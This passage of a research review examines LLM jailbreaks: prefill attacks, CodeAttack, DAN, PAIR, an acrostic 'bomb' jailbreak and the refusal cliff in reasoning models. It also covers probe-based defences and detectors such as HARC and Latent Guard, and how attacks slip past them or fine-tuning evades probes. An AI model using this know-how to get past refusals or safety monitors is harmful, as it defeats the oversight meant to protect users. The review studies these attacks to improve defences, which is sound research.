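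"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" describes training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary harmless examples. Before this training, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded on 42.1% of requests. Afterwards it succeeded on 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The improvement is good evidence that the original weakness came from what the model had learned to do partway through an answer. It is weaker evidence that the model had recognised the harm all along, since the new examples could also have taught it to react to harmful text in the answer.

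### Refusal can return in the middle of an answer

If the model is only continuing the opening it was given, a signal that a new answer is starting should weaken the prefill's effect. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that provides this signal. They let the model continue a harmful answer, then inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, leaving the prefill and the harmful text in the context.

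Without the defence, refusals on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in most of the models after a 25-token prefill. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. With the defence's extra tokens inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time even after a 500-token prefill. Several open models recovered to a similar degree. If the prefill had been keeping a block in force, the block should have survived the insertion, because the model could still attend to the prefill.

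Linear probes on the hidden states of the inserted tokens also distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, better than probes on the last word of the answer. In a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse after the insertion, the probe still detected nearly all the attacks. This fits refusal suppression, but the probe may be responding to the harmful answer in the context rather than to the harmful request. It may also be detecting refusal, because the inserted tokens are of the same kind as the post-instruction tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal signals.

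Models also often say they did not intend a prefilled answer when asked about it afterwards. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models whether they had meant what they had just written. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended an average of 25.3% of the answers. When they denied intending an answer, they mostly cited safety. These denials may be delayed refusals, even though they look like recognition of harm. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six of the models, those models became about as likely to say they had intended a prefilled answer as one they had written without a prefill.

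## Does the model recognise harm while it reasons and answers?

When a model denies having intended a prefilled answer, it is judging text it has already finished. Hidden states recorded while it was writing can show whether it recognised the harm at that point. Chua and colleagues examined hidden states during the answer because CodeAttack had left almost no harm signal in the prompt, yet the models still wrote harmful answers.

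### Harm and refusal in the answer

They averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: refusals (R), harmful answers (H) and benign answers to harmless requests (B). Because the models refuse plain harmful requests, the researchers ablated the refusal direction to make them write the harmful answers. The two directions, each scaled to length 1, are

harmfulness in the answer = H − B

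refusal in the answer = R − H

The refusal direction compares two kinds of answer to harmful requests, so the harmfulness of the request should largely cancel out.

In Llama-3.1-8B, answers obtained with DAN and PAIR scored high on both the harmfulness and refusal directions, close to other harmful answers. The PAIR result is more surprising because its prompts had a negative harm score. CodeAttack answers scored above benign ones on harmfulness but well below the other harmful answers, and their refusal score was negative in the late layers. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, except that CodeAttack's refusal score stayed near zero. Chua and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harmful content while writing it, even if they failed to recognise the request as harmful, but too late to change the course of the answer.

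The high harm scores are weaker evidence of harm recognition than they seem. The direction comes from harmful answers, and a successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer, so a high score may mean only that the jailbreak's answer resembles the text used to find the direction. Testing safe answers on dangerous subjects, such as an account of how police detect explosives, would show whether the direction tracks harm or just the topic. The researchers also measured each attack at the token where its score peaked, which favours high scores. CodeAttack's score could be lower because its answers contain code.

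The high refusal scores are even easier to misread. Suppose benign answers average (0, 0), harmful ones (4, 1) and refusals (4, 5). The harmfulness direction is then (4, 1) and the refusal direction (0, 4), with a cosine of 0.24, close to the 0.27 that Chua and colleagues report for Llama at layer 27. Along the refusal direction, benign answers score 0, harmful answers 1 and refusals 5. A harmful answer can therefore show a "refusal signal" compared with benign text and still score far below a refusal. Because the refusal direction is R minus H, the harmful answers used to build it must score below the refusals on average.

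Chua and colleagues' claim that recognition comes too late relies on Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. An average over 32 tokens cannot show when recognition begins or what delays the refusal.

### A refusal that waited for a new sentence

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised harm during one jailbreak in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The prompt asks the model to join the initial letters of several words, which spell "bomb", and explain how to make one. The model spelled out the word, began to give instructions, and refused in the next sentence.

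The researchers used attribution graphs, which approximate a model's computation as a network of interpretable features and the influences between them. Separate pathways supplied the letters, and the model combined them only by writing them down. Until then it had no internal representation of the whole word, and so no basis for treating the request as dangerous.

Once the model had written the word, it could recognise what the prompt was asking for, but it didn't stop because features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to finish the sentence. When the sentence ended, that pressure eased, and the model began the next one with "However" and refused.

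Neither explanation covers the whole episode. A probe at the end of the prompt would probably find little sign of harm, but only because the model had not yet solved the puzzle. After the model wrote the word, the harm signal was present, but the push to complete the sentence outweighed it. This is refusal suppression in the broad sense. This evidence comes from one prompt on one model, and attribution graphs capture only part of the computation. But the delay is consistent with the *Any-Depth Alignment* experiments, in which tokens that mark a new turn brought refusal back in the middle of a harmful answer. CodeAttack may work similarly.

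### Does reasoning give the model time to refuse?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that they could often predict whether a reasoning model would refuse before its reasoning had properly begun, even though writing a chain of thought before the final answer should give the model more time to notice harm and act on it. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the hidden state of the first reasoning token, and its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95 across four open models. A similar probe given only the word itself did little better than chance.

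That contrast helps to interpret a result in *First Token Matters* (2026), which found that words such as "Okay" and "Alright" dominate the start of reasoning. It describes the deep layers as overriding safety representations to start the reasoning. But these words dominated whether or not the final answer was harmful, so, unlike a prefill, an accepting word here doesn't commit the model to complying.

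To find out how much the rest of the reasoning matters, Ri and colleagues cut it off at various points and generated eight final answers from each. If q is the share of the eight that are refusals, the measure of how open the outcome remains is

variance = 4q(1 − q)

The disagreement score is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning. A 95 to 5 split gives 0.19, so the outcome was mostly settled by then. The average could be the same if four-fifths of the cases were completely settled and the rest were evenly split.

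*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) seems to conflict with this, because it finds that the chain of thought causally influences refusal. However, to locate the decision, it selected prompts for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, then regenerated the text ten times after each sentence. Both results can be true if reasoning decides the outcome for a minority of prompts, usually early on. Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts in any model. It did not reduce both harmful answers and mistaken refusals in any model. Three of the four models became more compliant, and the fourth refused more.

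The probe predicts refusal, so these results don't show whether the models recognise harm. A model that is about to comply may still have represented the request as harmful. The harmful prompts came from difficult safety benchmarks, and the study didn't compare jailbreaks with plain versions of the same requests.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to estimate the probability of refusal from the hidden state at each token of the chain of thought. In reasoning models with weak safety training, this estimate rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed template that closes the reasoning just before the answer.

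The safer models showed little or no drop at that point, so the closing tokens alone are unlikely to cause it. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and increased refusals. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that generating a chain of thought suppresses a model's safety behaviour. Its remedy is to train the model to represent the risk before it starts reasoning.

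Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, mostly in the deeper layers, by applying the probe to each head's output separately. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. This is causal evidence that these heads help prevent refusal, though the researchers warn that removing heads can damage other abilities and that a model may compensate for the loss.

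They also used the size of the drop to choose training examples:

misalignment score = highest refusal score during reasoning − refusal score at the end

A request whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 has a misalignment score of 0.7. Training on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, lowered attack success on one benchmark from 32.0% to 5.0% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Training on the full set lowered it slightly further, to 2.5% and 1.0%. The fact that 700 examples were enough for most of the improvement might suggest that the models could already identify the harmful requests, but small training sets can also teach a model to refuse more in general.

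Yin and colleagues interpret the high score during the reasoning as recognition of harm and the drop at the end as suppressed refusal. The probe can't separate harm recognition from refusal, because its training set contrasted refusals of AdvBench requests with ordinary answers to UltraChat requests, which differ in both harmfulness and refusal. The drop fits a weakened refusal signal if the probe mainly tracks refusal, but it would be harm recognition suppression if the probe mainly tracks harm. Measuring a separate harmfulness direction at the closing tokens would help decide between these explanations.

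The models' written output gives some support to the first reading. Qin and colleagues found that models admit risk in roleplay, and *Self-Jailbreaking* reports such admissions without any attack prompt. After training on harmless reasoning tasks, models reasoned their way into answering plainly harmful requests, and in more than 85% of these cases they acknowledged the harm. They also classified requests as safe or harmful with 95% to 99% accuracy, so the training had not erased their ability to recognise harm. However, a written admission doesn't measure hidden states, and Yin and colleagues point out that a chain of thought may not reflect what drives the answer.

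### Training harm and refusal to appear together

If jailbreaks exploit a gap between recognising harm and refusing, closing the gap should make them fail. Chua and colleagues designed their training method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), on this basis. For a harmful request, the coupling loss is

loss = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

where p_harm is the cosine between the hidden state at t_inst and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the cosine between the hidden state at t_post-inst and the refusal direction. Training lowers the loss by raising whichever cosine is below 0.5. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive value of either cosine. A second loss of the same form applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer and uses the two answer directions. It is there to catch requests that look harmless until the model starts to answer them.

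Suppose a persona prompt has a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1. Its loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. Training would raise that signal just as much if p_harm were 0, because each term of the loss depends on only one signal. The loss trains the model to show both signals on harmful requests, without requiring that one cause the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. It builds up because they recompute the directions every 200 steps as the model changes.

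After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the targeted layers and those just after them. DAN and PAIR prompts moved towards plain harmful requests on both directions, while CodeAttack prompts stayed near harmless ones. The average harmfulness of answers under four attacks fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper calls this figure the attack success rate, but it is the judge's average grade, rescaled, so 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer was vague and graded 2 out of 5.

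CodeAttack was the most resistant of the four, falling only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama, while PAIR fell from 0.470 to 0.060. This is what one would expect if coupling works only when there is a harm signal to couple. Chua and colleagues explain it by saying that CodeAttack prompts are nearly orthogonal to both directions and so give the coupling loss almost no gradient (the slope that training follows). The formula for the loss implies the opposite. The gradient of a cosine p with respect to a hidden state h has length

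√(1 − p²) / |h|

which is greatest when p is 0. A prompt orthogonal to both directions would therefore receive a strong correction if it were in the training data. A likelier reason for the weak effect is that the training data contained few requests disguised as code, if any.

### How much does the coupling itself explain?

HARC also directly rewards the model for writing refusals to harmful requests. Another term keeps its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's. Chua and colleagues added these parts one at a time, which makes it possible to estimate what coupling contributes. The table gives the average harmfulness score under PAIR, CodeAttack and the persuasion attack PAP, and the share of safe requests refused on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

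| Training | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: safe requests refused | Qwen: harmfulness | Qwen: safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text, with harmless behaviour preserved | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, plus coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus coupling in the answer | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
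| The same, plus coupling in both (HARC) | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

In Llama, HARC lowered the score by 0.372. Refusal training with harmless behaviour preserved accounts for 0.259 of that (about 70%), and adding coupling accounts for the rest. In Qwen, each contributes about half. The coupling losses add to the reduction, but the headline figures overstate their effect. These shares also depend on the order in which the parts were added, because no version used coupling without refusal training.

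Training on refusal text alone also reproduces much of the pattern across attacks. In Llama, it lowered PAIR's success rate to 0.047, slightly below HARC's 0.060, but raised CodeAttack's from 0.350 to 0.455. Refusal training can therefore work against PAIR and fail against CodeAttack without explicitly linking harm to refusal. The researchers measured the success of four attacks after training, but not of DAN, the attack that best fits refusal suppression in Llama.

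CodeAttack gives the clearest test of the reasoning behind the method. If the harm signal appears only during the answer, coupling in the answer should help much more than coupling in the prompt. In Llama, coupling in the answer lowered the CodeAttack score from 0.390 to 0.220, and coupling in the prompt lowered it to 0.270. Coupling in the prompt worked better in Qwen, where it lowered the score from 0.490 to 0.270, compared with 0.330 for coupling in the answer. In both models, coupling in both places worked less well than coupling in the better one alone. These are single training runs with 100 prompts per attack, so small differences may be noise, but the results don't support the idea that CodeAttack can be caught only during the answer.

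Chua and colleagues accept that coupling at both positions isn't needed for robustness alone, but argue that it leads to fewer mistaken refusals. The difference in mistaken refusal rates is only about one request in Llama (3.9% against 3.5%), but is larger in Qwen (5.7% against 2.6%).

HARC stands out for its low rate of mistaken refusals, because other methods can make attacks fail without coupling. In the same comparison, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought Llama's average under the four attacks to 0.067, below HARC's 0.092. But the model then refused 48.8% of the safe XSTest requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off after training an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts. Attack success on one benchmark fell from 11.5% to about 2% or 3%, while refusals rose from 20–22%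 to 74–84% for harmless requests written like jailbreaks and from 4.5% to 32–36% for plain harmless requests.

Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC on harmless requests put through the same attacks, a control that many of the internal measurements also lack. They measured excessive refusal with XSTest and one other benchmark, which consist mostly of ordinary requests, so a model that had learned to refuse anything resembling PAIR's style could still do well on them.

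The movement of DAN and PAIR towards the harmful region is also limited evidence about mechanism, because training rewarded high readings along those directions. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that models trained on the signal from a fixed harm probe learned to shift their hidden states across its boundary. Their answers remained largely harmful, and harm could still be read from the hidden states. HARC recomputes its directions, which makes this kind of evasion harder, and its answers did become less harmful. But the new readings can't independently confirm that recognised harm now causes refusal.

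Stronger coupling does not always mean a better model. When Mistral 7B was trained against continually updated attacks, an early version had high coupling and resisted attacks well, but refused safe prompts too often to be of much use. Later versions were more useful and less tightly coupled, though some attacks worked again. Ordinary fine-tuning also led to low coupling, yet that model was substantially less robust, so coupling alone does not determine how well a model resists attacks.

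*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains models to have several refusal directions, so that an attack has to suppress more than one. In each of the three trained models, four to six of the directions could each, on their own, make the model refuse a substantial share of harmless requests. This addresses refusal suppression but does not strengthen the link between refusal and harm, so a request that the model never recognises as harmful could still leave all of the directions inactive.

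A more direct test of coupling would be to train one version of HARC with only the harm terms of the loss and another with only the refusal terms. If the refusal terms alone gave the same protection as the full loss, HARC would be a precise form of refusal training. If both were necessary, that would be better evidence that the original models recognised the harm but lacked a reliable link between recognising it and refusing.

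## Can the model's own harm signal detect jailbreaks, and does it really measure harm?

HARC retrains a model so that harm and refusal rise together. A developer could instead leave the model unchanged, measure its harm signal while it processes a request, and block the answer if the signal is high. Zhao and colleagues proposed such a detector, Latent Guard, based on their finding that hidden states at t_inst cluster by harmfulness.

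### How Latent Guard works

Latent Guard checks whether the hidden state at t_inst is closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or to the cluster of accepted harmless ones. In the toy example, the harmful cluster is centred at (5, 4) and the harmless one at (1, 1). Latent Guard would flag the jailbreak that moved a request to (5, 1), because that point is 3 units from the harmful centre and 4 from the harmless one. It would miss the jailbreak that moved the request to (2, 2), which is about 3.6 units from the harmful centre and 1.4 from the harmless one. When Latent Guard flags a request, the system can cut off the model's reply. The check adds very little computation because the model computes the hidden state anyway.

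Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise unsafe text. They tested both on jailbreaks that had succeeded against the model under study (adversarial suffixes, persuasion prompts and templates), harmful requests that the model answered without a jailbreak, and harmless requests that it refused. Latent Guard was competitive overall and better in some cases. Its clearest advantage was on persuasion prompts, where it identified 75% of those that had worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

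Accuracy on a set that contains only attacks is a detection rate, and a detector can raise that rate by flagging more prompts of every kind. Llama Guard 3 may have missed so many persuasion prompts partly because its threshold is stricter. A fairer comparison would adjust both detectors until they flagged the same share of harmless persuasive prompts. However, the test also put Latent Guard at a disadvantage if a strong harm signal makes refusal more likely, because the prompts that got past Qwen2 would then probably have weaker signals than persuasion attempts in general.

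Latent Guard also did well on the harmless requests that the model had refused. A detector that simply flagged more of everything would have done badly on them. A developer could use Latent Guard's verdicts to let the model answer such requests.

When Latent Guard flags a successful jailbreak, the harm signal it measures has not reversed, which favours refusal suppression. The signal may still have weakened, as it did for the toy request at (5, 1), and the flag doesn't show whether the refusal signal fell or a compliance signal outweighed it. A missed jailbreak is harder to interpret. The attack may have suppressed harm recognition, but it is also possible that t_inst lies in a harmless wrapper, that the model has not decoded the request by that point, or that the request belongs to a category of harm far from the average of the harmful cluster.

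### Harm recognition after harmful fine-tuning

An attacker can also remove refusals by fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that this left the harm signal "largely unchanged", so Latent Guard should keep working on the altered model. (Their forum summary has the fine-tuned model viewing the harmful instructions as "harmless". This must be a slip for "harmful", since the sentence before it says that the harm signal is robust to fine-tuning.)

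This robustness is of little use against someone who downloads an open model, because that person can run it without the detector. It is more useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, where the company controls the monitoring. How much the result shows also depends on whether the clusters from before the fine-tuning still classify requests correctly. If they do, the representation has hardly moved. If the detector needs new clusters, the information has survived, but possibly in a different form.

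The attacker in this test did not train against the detector. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* found that training can teach a model to evade a fixed probe, so the detector's robustness may not extend to an attacker who can query it.

### Do probes learn harm or phrasing?

The main objection to detectors of this kind comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the last-layer hidden state of the prompt's last token, using seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. They then trained classifiers on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on datasets not used in training. The table shows some of the results, including the best and worst for harmful prompts.

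| Model | Harmful training data | Accuracy on familiar data | New harmless data (Dolly) | New harmful data (HarmBench) | New harmful data (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

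Across all the models, the probes' accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on new harmful data but by only 4 to 21 points on new harmless data. The paper's text gives the range as 15 to 99 points, which leaves out the smallest drops in its table. The probes mostly failed by labelling harmful requests benign, which is the more dangerous error for a monitor. Using larger models did not consistently help.

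To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same datasets. It scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. A probe's high score on familiar data is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything beyond vocabulary, though it doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary either.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but kept the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these prompts malicious. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts to remove the original phrasing, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them benign. The phrasing had evidently caused most of the false alarms. The probes also gave false alarms on 40%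 to 80% of the prompts in the safe half of XSTest, which are harmless requests containing alarming words, so vocabulary mattered too.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness, but the models might still represent harm. Suppose a hidden state has one number for harm and another for phrasing, with the harmless training requests at (0, 0) and the harmful ones at (1, 3). A difference-of-means probe scores each request by its dot product with (1, 3). Its threshold is the score of the midpoint between the groups, 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 5. A harmful request with unfamiliar phrasing, at (1, 0), scores only 1, so the probe classifies it as harmless. A harmless request phrased like the harmful training data, at (0, 3), scores 9, so the probe classifies it as harmful. The probe makes both kinds of error that Wang and colleagues observed, even though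 the first number is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one.

The probes' position may also have mattered. They read the last token of the prompt, where the Latent Guard paper found mainly a refusal signal, and the last layer, where the model is about to choose its next word. But the probes don't seem to have learned refusal either, since chat models refuse nearly all AdvBench requests and these probes labelled fewer than half of them malicious.

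The objection applies most to the jailbreak measurements in *Representation Engineering*, *HARC* and the work on the refusal cliff, which contrast AdvBench with chatbot conversations. It applies less to Ball and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Chowdhury and colleagues, who paired each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one.

### Harmless requests that sound alarming

Kwon tested whether a harm probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, was only detecting alarming words. XSTest's safe requests, which are worded to sound harmful, received an average score of 0.21 out of 1, and only 12% scored above 0.5. A probe that only detected violent vocabulary should have given them high scores.

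The probe performed worse on unfamiliar harmful requests, however. Its average score was 0.49 for XSTest's unsafe requests, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench requests. The AUC for separating the safe and unsafe halves of XSTest was 0.79, well above chance but far below the 0.99 or more that the same kind of probe reached on familiar data. When Kwon added a second source of harmful prompts to the training data, the probe caught more unsafe requests, but false alarms on the safe ones rose from 12% to 64%. The 64% rate is within the range *False Sense of Security* reports, so the choice of training data could explain much of the apparent disagreement.

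Kwon then compared AdvBench requests that contain alarming words with AdvBench requests that don't. The harmless requests came from XSTest and Alpaca.

| Requests | Share refused | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without alarming words | 8% | 0.035 |

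Alarming words made no difference to the probe's score for harmful requests. The third row also helps show whether a probe at the end of the prompt measures harm or refusal, a question that has complicated several earlier results. Qwen refused most of the harmless requests with alarming words, but the probe scored few such requests above 0.5. The probe must therefore have scored many requests as harmless that Qwen then refused, which a probe for refusal would not do.

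The comparison doesn't resolve the objection about phrasing. An AdvBench request without alarming words is still phrased like the rest of AdvBench, so a probe that detected the dataset's style would give the same scores. Putting harmless content into AdvBench's sentences, as *False Sense of Security* did, would test this. Kwon points out that the problem doesn't affect the prefill study's main comparison, because the refused and answered requests came from the same dataset. The problem does limit the probe's value as a detector. The probe flagged every attacked request with no false alarms, but the attacked requests all came from AdvBench and the harmless ones came from Alpaca.

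### Asking the model to classify the request

One way to make a probe less dependent on its training data is to prompt the model to represent the distinction the probe is meant to detect. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input, and placed the probe at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the extra text, so the model's answer to the user doesn't change. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B with 13 datasets, each time training on 12 and testing on the one left out.

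The table shows the average change in AUC, in percentage points, compared with a probe that used no added text.

| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify it as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

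In Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones. David and Fomin infer that the format of the task improves the ranking and that naming the real classes mainly helps when the detector must keep false alarms very low. The gains were largest where the original probe was weakest. In Llama, for example, the AUC on HarmBench rose from 81% to 91%.

David and Fomin present the meaningless labels as a partial reply to *False Sense of Security*. "A" and "B" contain no attack vocabulary, so the improvement doesn't come from alarming words in the instruction. But the user's message can contain such words, and the probe may still rely on them. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe measures harm itself.

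David and Fomin's results are more encouraging about whether a probe can transfer to new data. Without any added text, a malicious direction from some sources separated malicious from benign prompts in an unseen source with an AUC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen. In Gemma the AUC was 0.74, and the classification instruction raised it to 0.93. These figures may be compatible with the near-zero accuracies in *False Sense of Security* because, as with translated requests, harmful requests can still rank above benign ones even if unfamiliar phrasing pushes them all below the old boundary. David and Fomin also trained on many more sources, which gives a probe less opportunity to rely on the style of any one of them.

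A probe placed after the instruction measures what the model represents once it has been asked to make a classification. It could detect harm that the model would have ignored or never recognized if it had simply answered the request. The probe may therefore be a better monitor than Latent Guard but give less evidence about the model's state during an ordinary attack.

### Detecting an attack without detecting harm

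A detector can also catch a jailbreak by recognising the attack's template instead of the harm in the request. Both of the concepts *JBShield* uses can reflect the template, so much of its 95% average accuracy could come from this. It may still detect the attacks it was built for well.

*JBShield* also relies on the last token of the prompt. According to Kwon, Shravan Doda (2026) later found that probes at the last token miss many jailbreaks because the evidence is at earlier tokens.

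*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* describes a detector that spreads the measurement over many attention heads. It projects each head's output at the end of the instruction onto the refusal direction, then standardises the result:

z = (projection − average for harmless prompts) / standard deviation for harmless prompts

A head that normally varies by 2 units and rises by 6 gets a z score of 3, as does a head that normally varies by 0.5 and rises by 1.5. The detector keeps the heads whose scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap least, and averages the highest few z scores for each new prompt. An attack that suppresses some of these heads can still trigger the detector through others. The paper describes what remains as harmful features, but the detector measures them along the refusal direction. A detection could therefore mean that parts of the refusal signal have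 survived, which would favour explaining the jailbreak by a compliance signal rather than by the removal of refusal.

### Why the threshold matters

A working monitor needs a threshold, and Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond AUROC* how much the monitor's performance depends on where that threshold comes from. (AUROC is another name for the AUC.) They tested four detectors that use a model's internal activity, including a plain linear probe, on twelve kinds of jailbreak and four models. For each detector, they set the threshold so that only a chosen share of harmless prompts would score above it.

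With a 5% limit on false alarms, set using a curated set of instructions called Dolly, the linear probe in Llama 2 caught 95.4% of attacks on average. But it also flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users. With a threshold based on such messages, false alarms fell to 4.0% and detection to 70.5%. With a 1% limit, the probe detected 36.3% of attacks, and the best average for any internal detector was 41.6%.

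Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate and a 41.6% detection rate would flag 9,990 harmless prompts and 416 attacks. Only about 4% of the flagged prompts would be attacks, and the detector would miss more than half of all attacks.

The AUC can hide this weakness. Suppose that every prompt of some attack scores higher than 93% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 7%. The AUC is 0.93, but a threshold that lets through 95% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly this pattern for SAA, the attack that combines a template with a suffix. In Llama 3, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.918 on SAA prompts but caught only 0.2% of them when limited to flagging 5% of harmless prompts. A check that looks only for improbable text, without using the model's hidden states to measure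 harm, caught every SAA prompt in three of the four models.

The suffix caused much of MTK's failure to detect SAA prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different harmful requests into the SAA template, with and without a suffix. In Llama 3, removing the suffix raised MTK's detection rate from 0.7% to 96.9%. MTK compares a prompt with stored malicious and benign examples, and flags any prompt whose pattern of similarity is unusual for a benign one. It therefore measures harm only indirectly, although the result looks like harm recognition suppression. In three of the models, SAA prompts were less similar to the malicious examples than ordinary harmless prompts were.

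The detection rate also depends on which examples the detector stores. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a third of one group of malicious examples with prompts that resembled SAA, detection of SAA in Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. In Mistral, a similar change cut average detection of the other attacks from 47.2% to 9.5%. The language model itself did not change, so its representation of each prompt cannot have changed. If the detector would have caught a jailbreak with different stored examples, missing it is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise harm.

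Tehabsim and colleagues counted attack prompts whether or not they produced harmful answers. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, so detection rates could be lower against attackers who are.

### Decodable, represented and used

Harm is decodable if some classifier can recover it from the hidden states. This condition is easy to meet, because hidden states retain a lot of information about the words in the prompt, and naive Bayes could separate harmful from harmless prompts in most of the datasets using the words alone. Decodability is enough for a detector if the classifier keeps working on new prompts.

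To represent harm itself, the model must compute something that dangerous requests share across topics and wordings, and that distinguishes killing a person from killing a computer process. Kwon's AUC of 0.79 on XSTest and the transfer between sources in *Prompted to Discriminate* are moderate evidence that it does. The reply inversion task adds causal evidence, although the result did not replicate cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B.

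Even if the signal measures harm, the model may not use it to decide whether to refuse. If the signal always determined that decision, Latent Guard would be pointless, because it would flag exactly the requests that the model already refuses. Fine-tuning changed the model's response without changing the harm signal, which preceded a refusal before the training and an answer afterwards. But a signal can influence a decision without determining it. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, copying the harm direction between requests reproduced only part of the shift in refusal.

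A direction that detects harm very well can still be an imprecise way to control the model's response to it, as Kwon's steering results show. Adding the harm direction at every token under the prefill attack made the model refuse 58% of harmful requests but also 40% of harmless ones. When Kwon added it only to the answer, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones.

A probe could also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a jailbreak if it reads a harm signal that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has two signals, A and B, which are both 1 for plain harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and it refuses whenever B is above 0.5. A probe trained on plain requests might depend entirely on A, because A and B are identical on those requests. If a jailbreak lowers B to 0 and leaves A at 1, the probe still detects harm while the model complies. A researcher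 would conclude that the jailbreak left harm recognition intact, even though it removed the only harm signal the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

To rule this out, a researcher could take plain harmful requests and shift the model's activations along the probe's direction until the probe scores match those of harmless requests. If the model stopped refusing, and an equally large shift in a random direction did not have this effect, its refusals would depend on what the probe measures. If it kept refusing, the probe might still be a useful detector, but a high score during a jailbreak would be poor evidence for refusal suppression.
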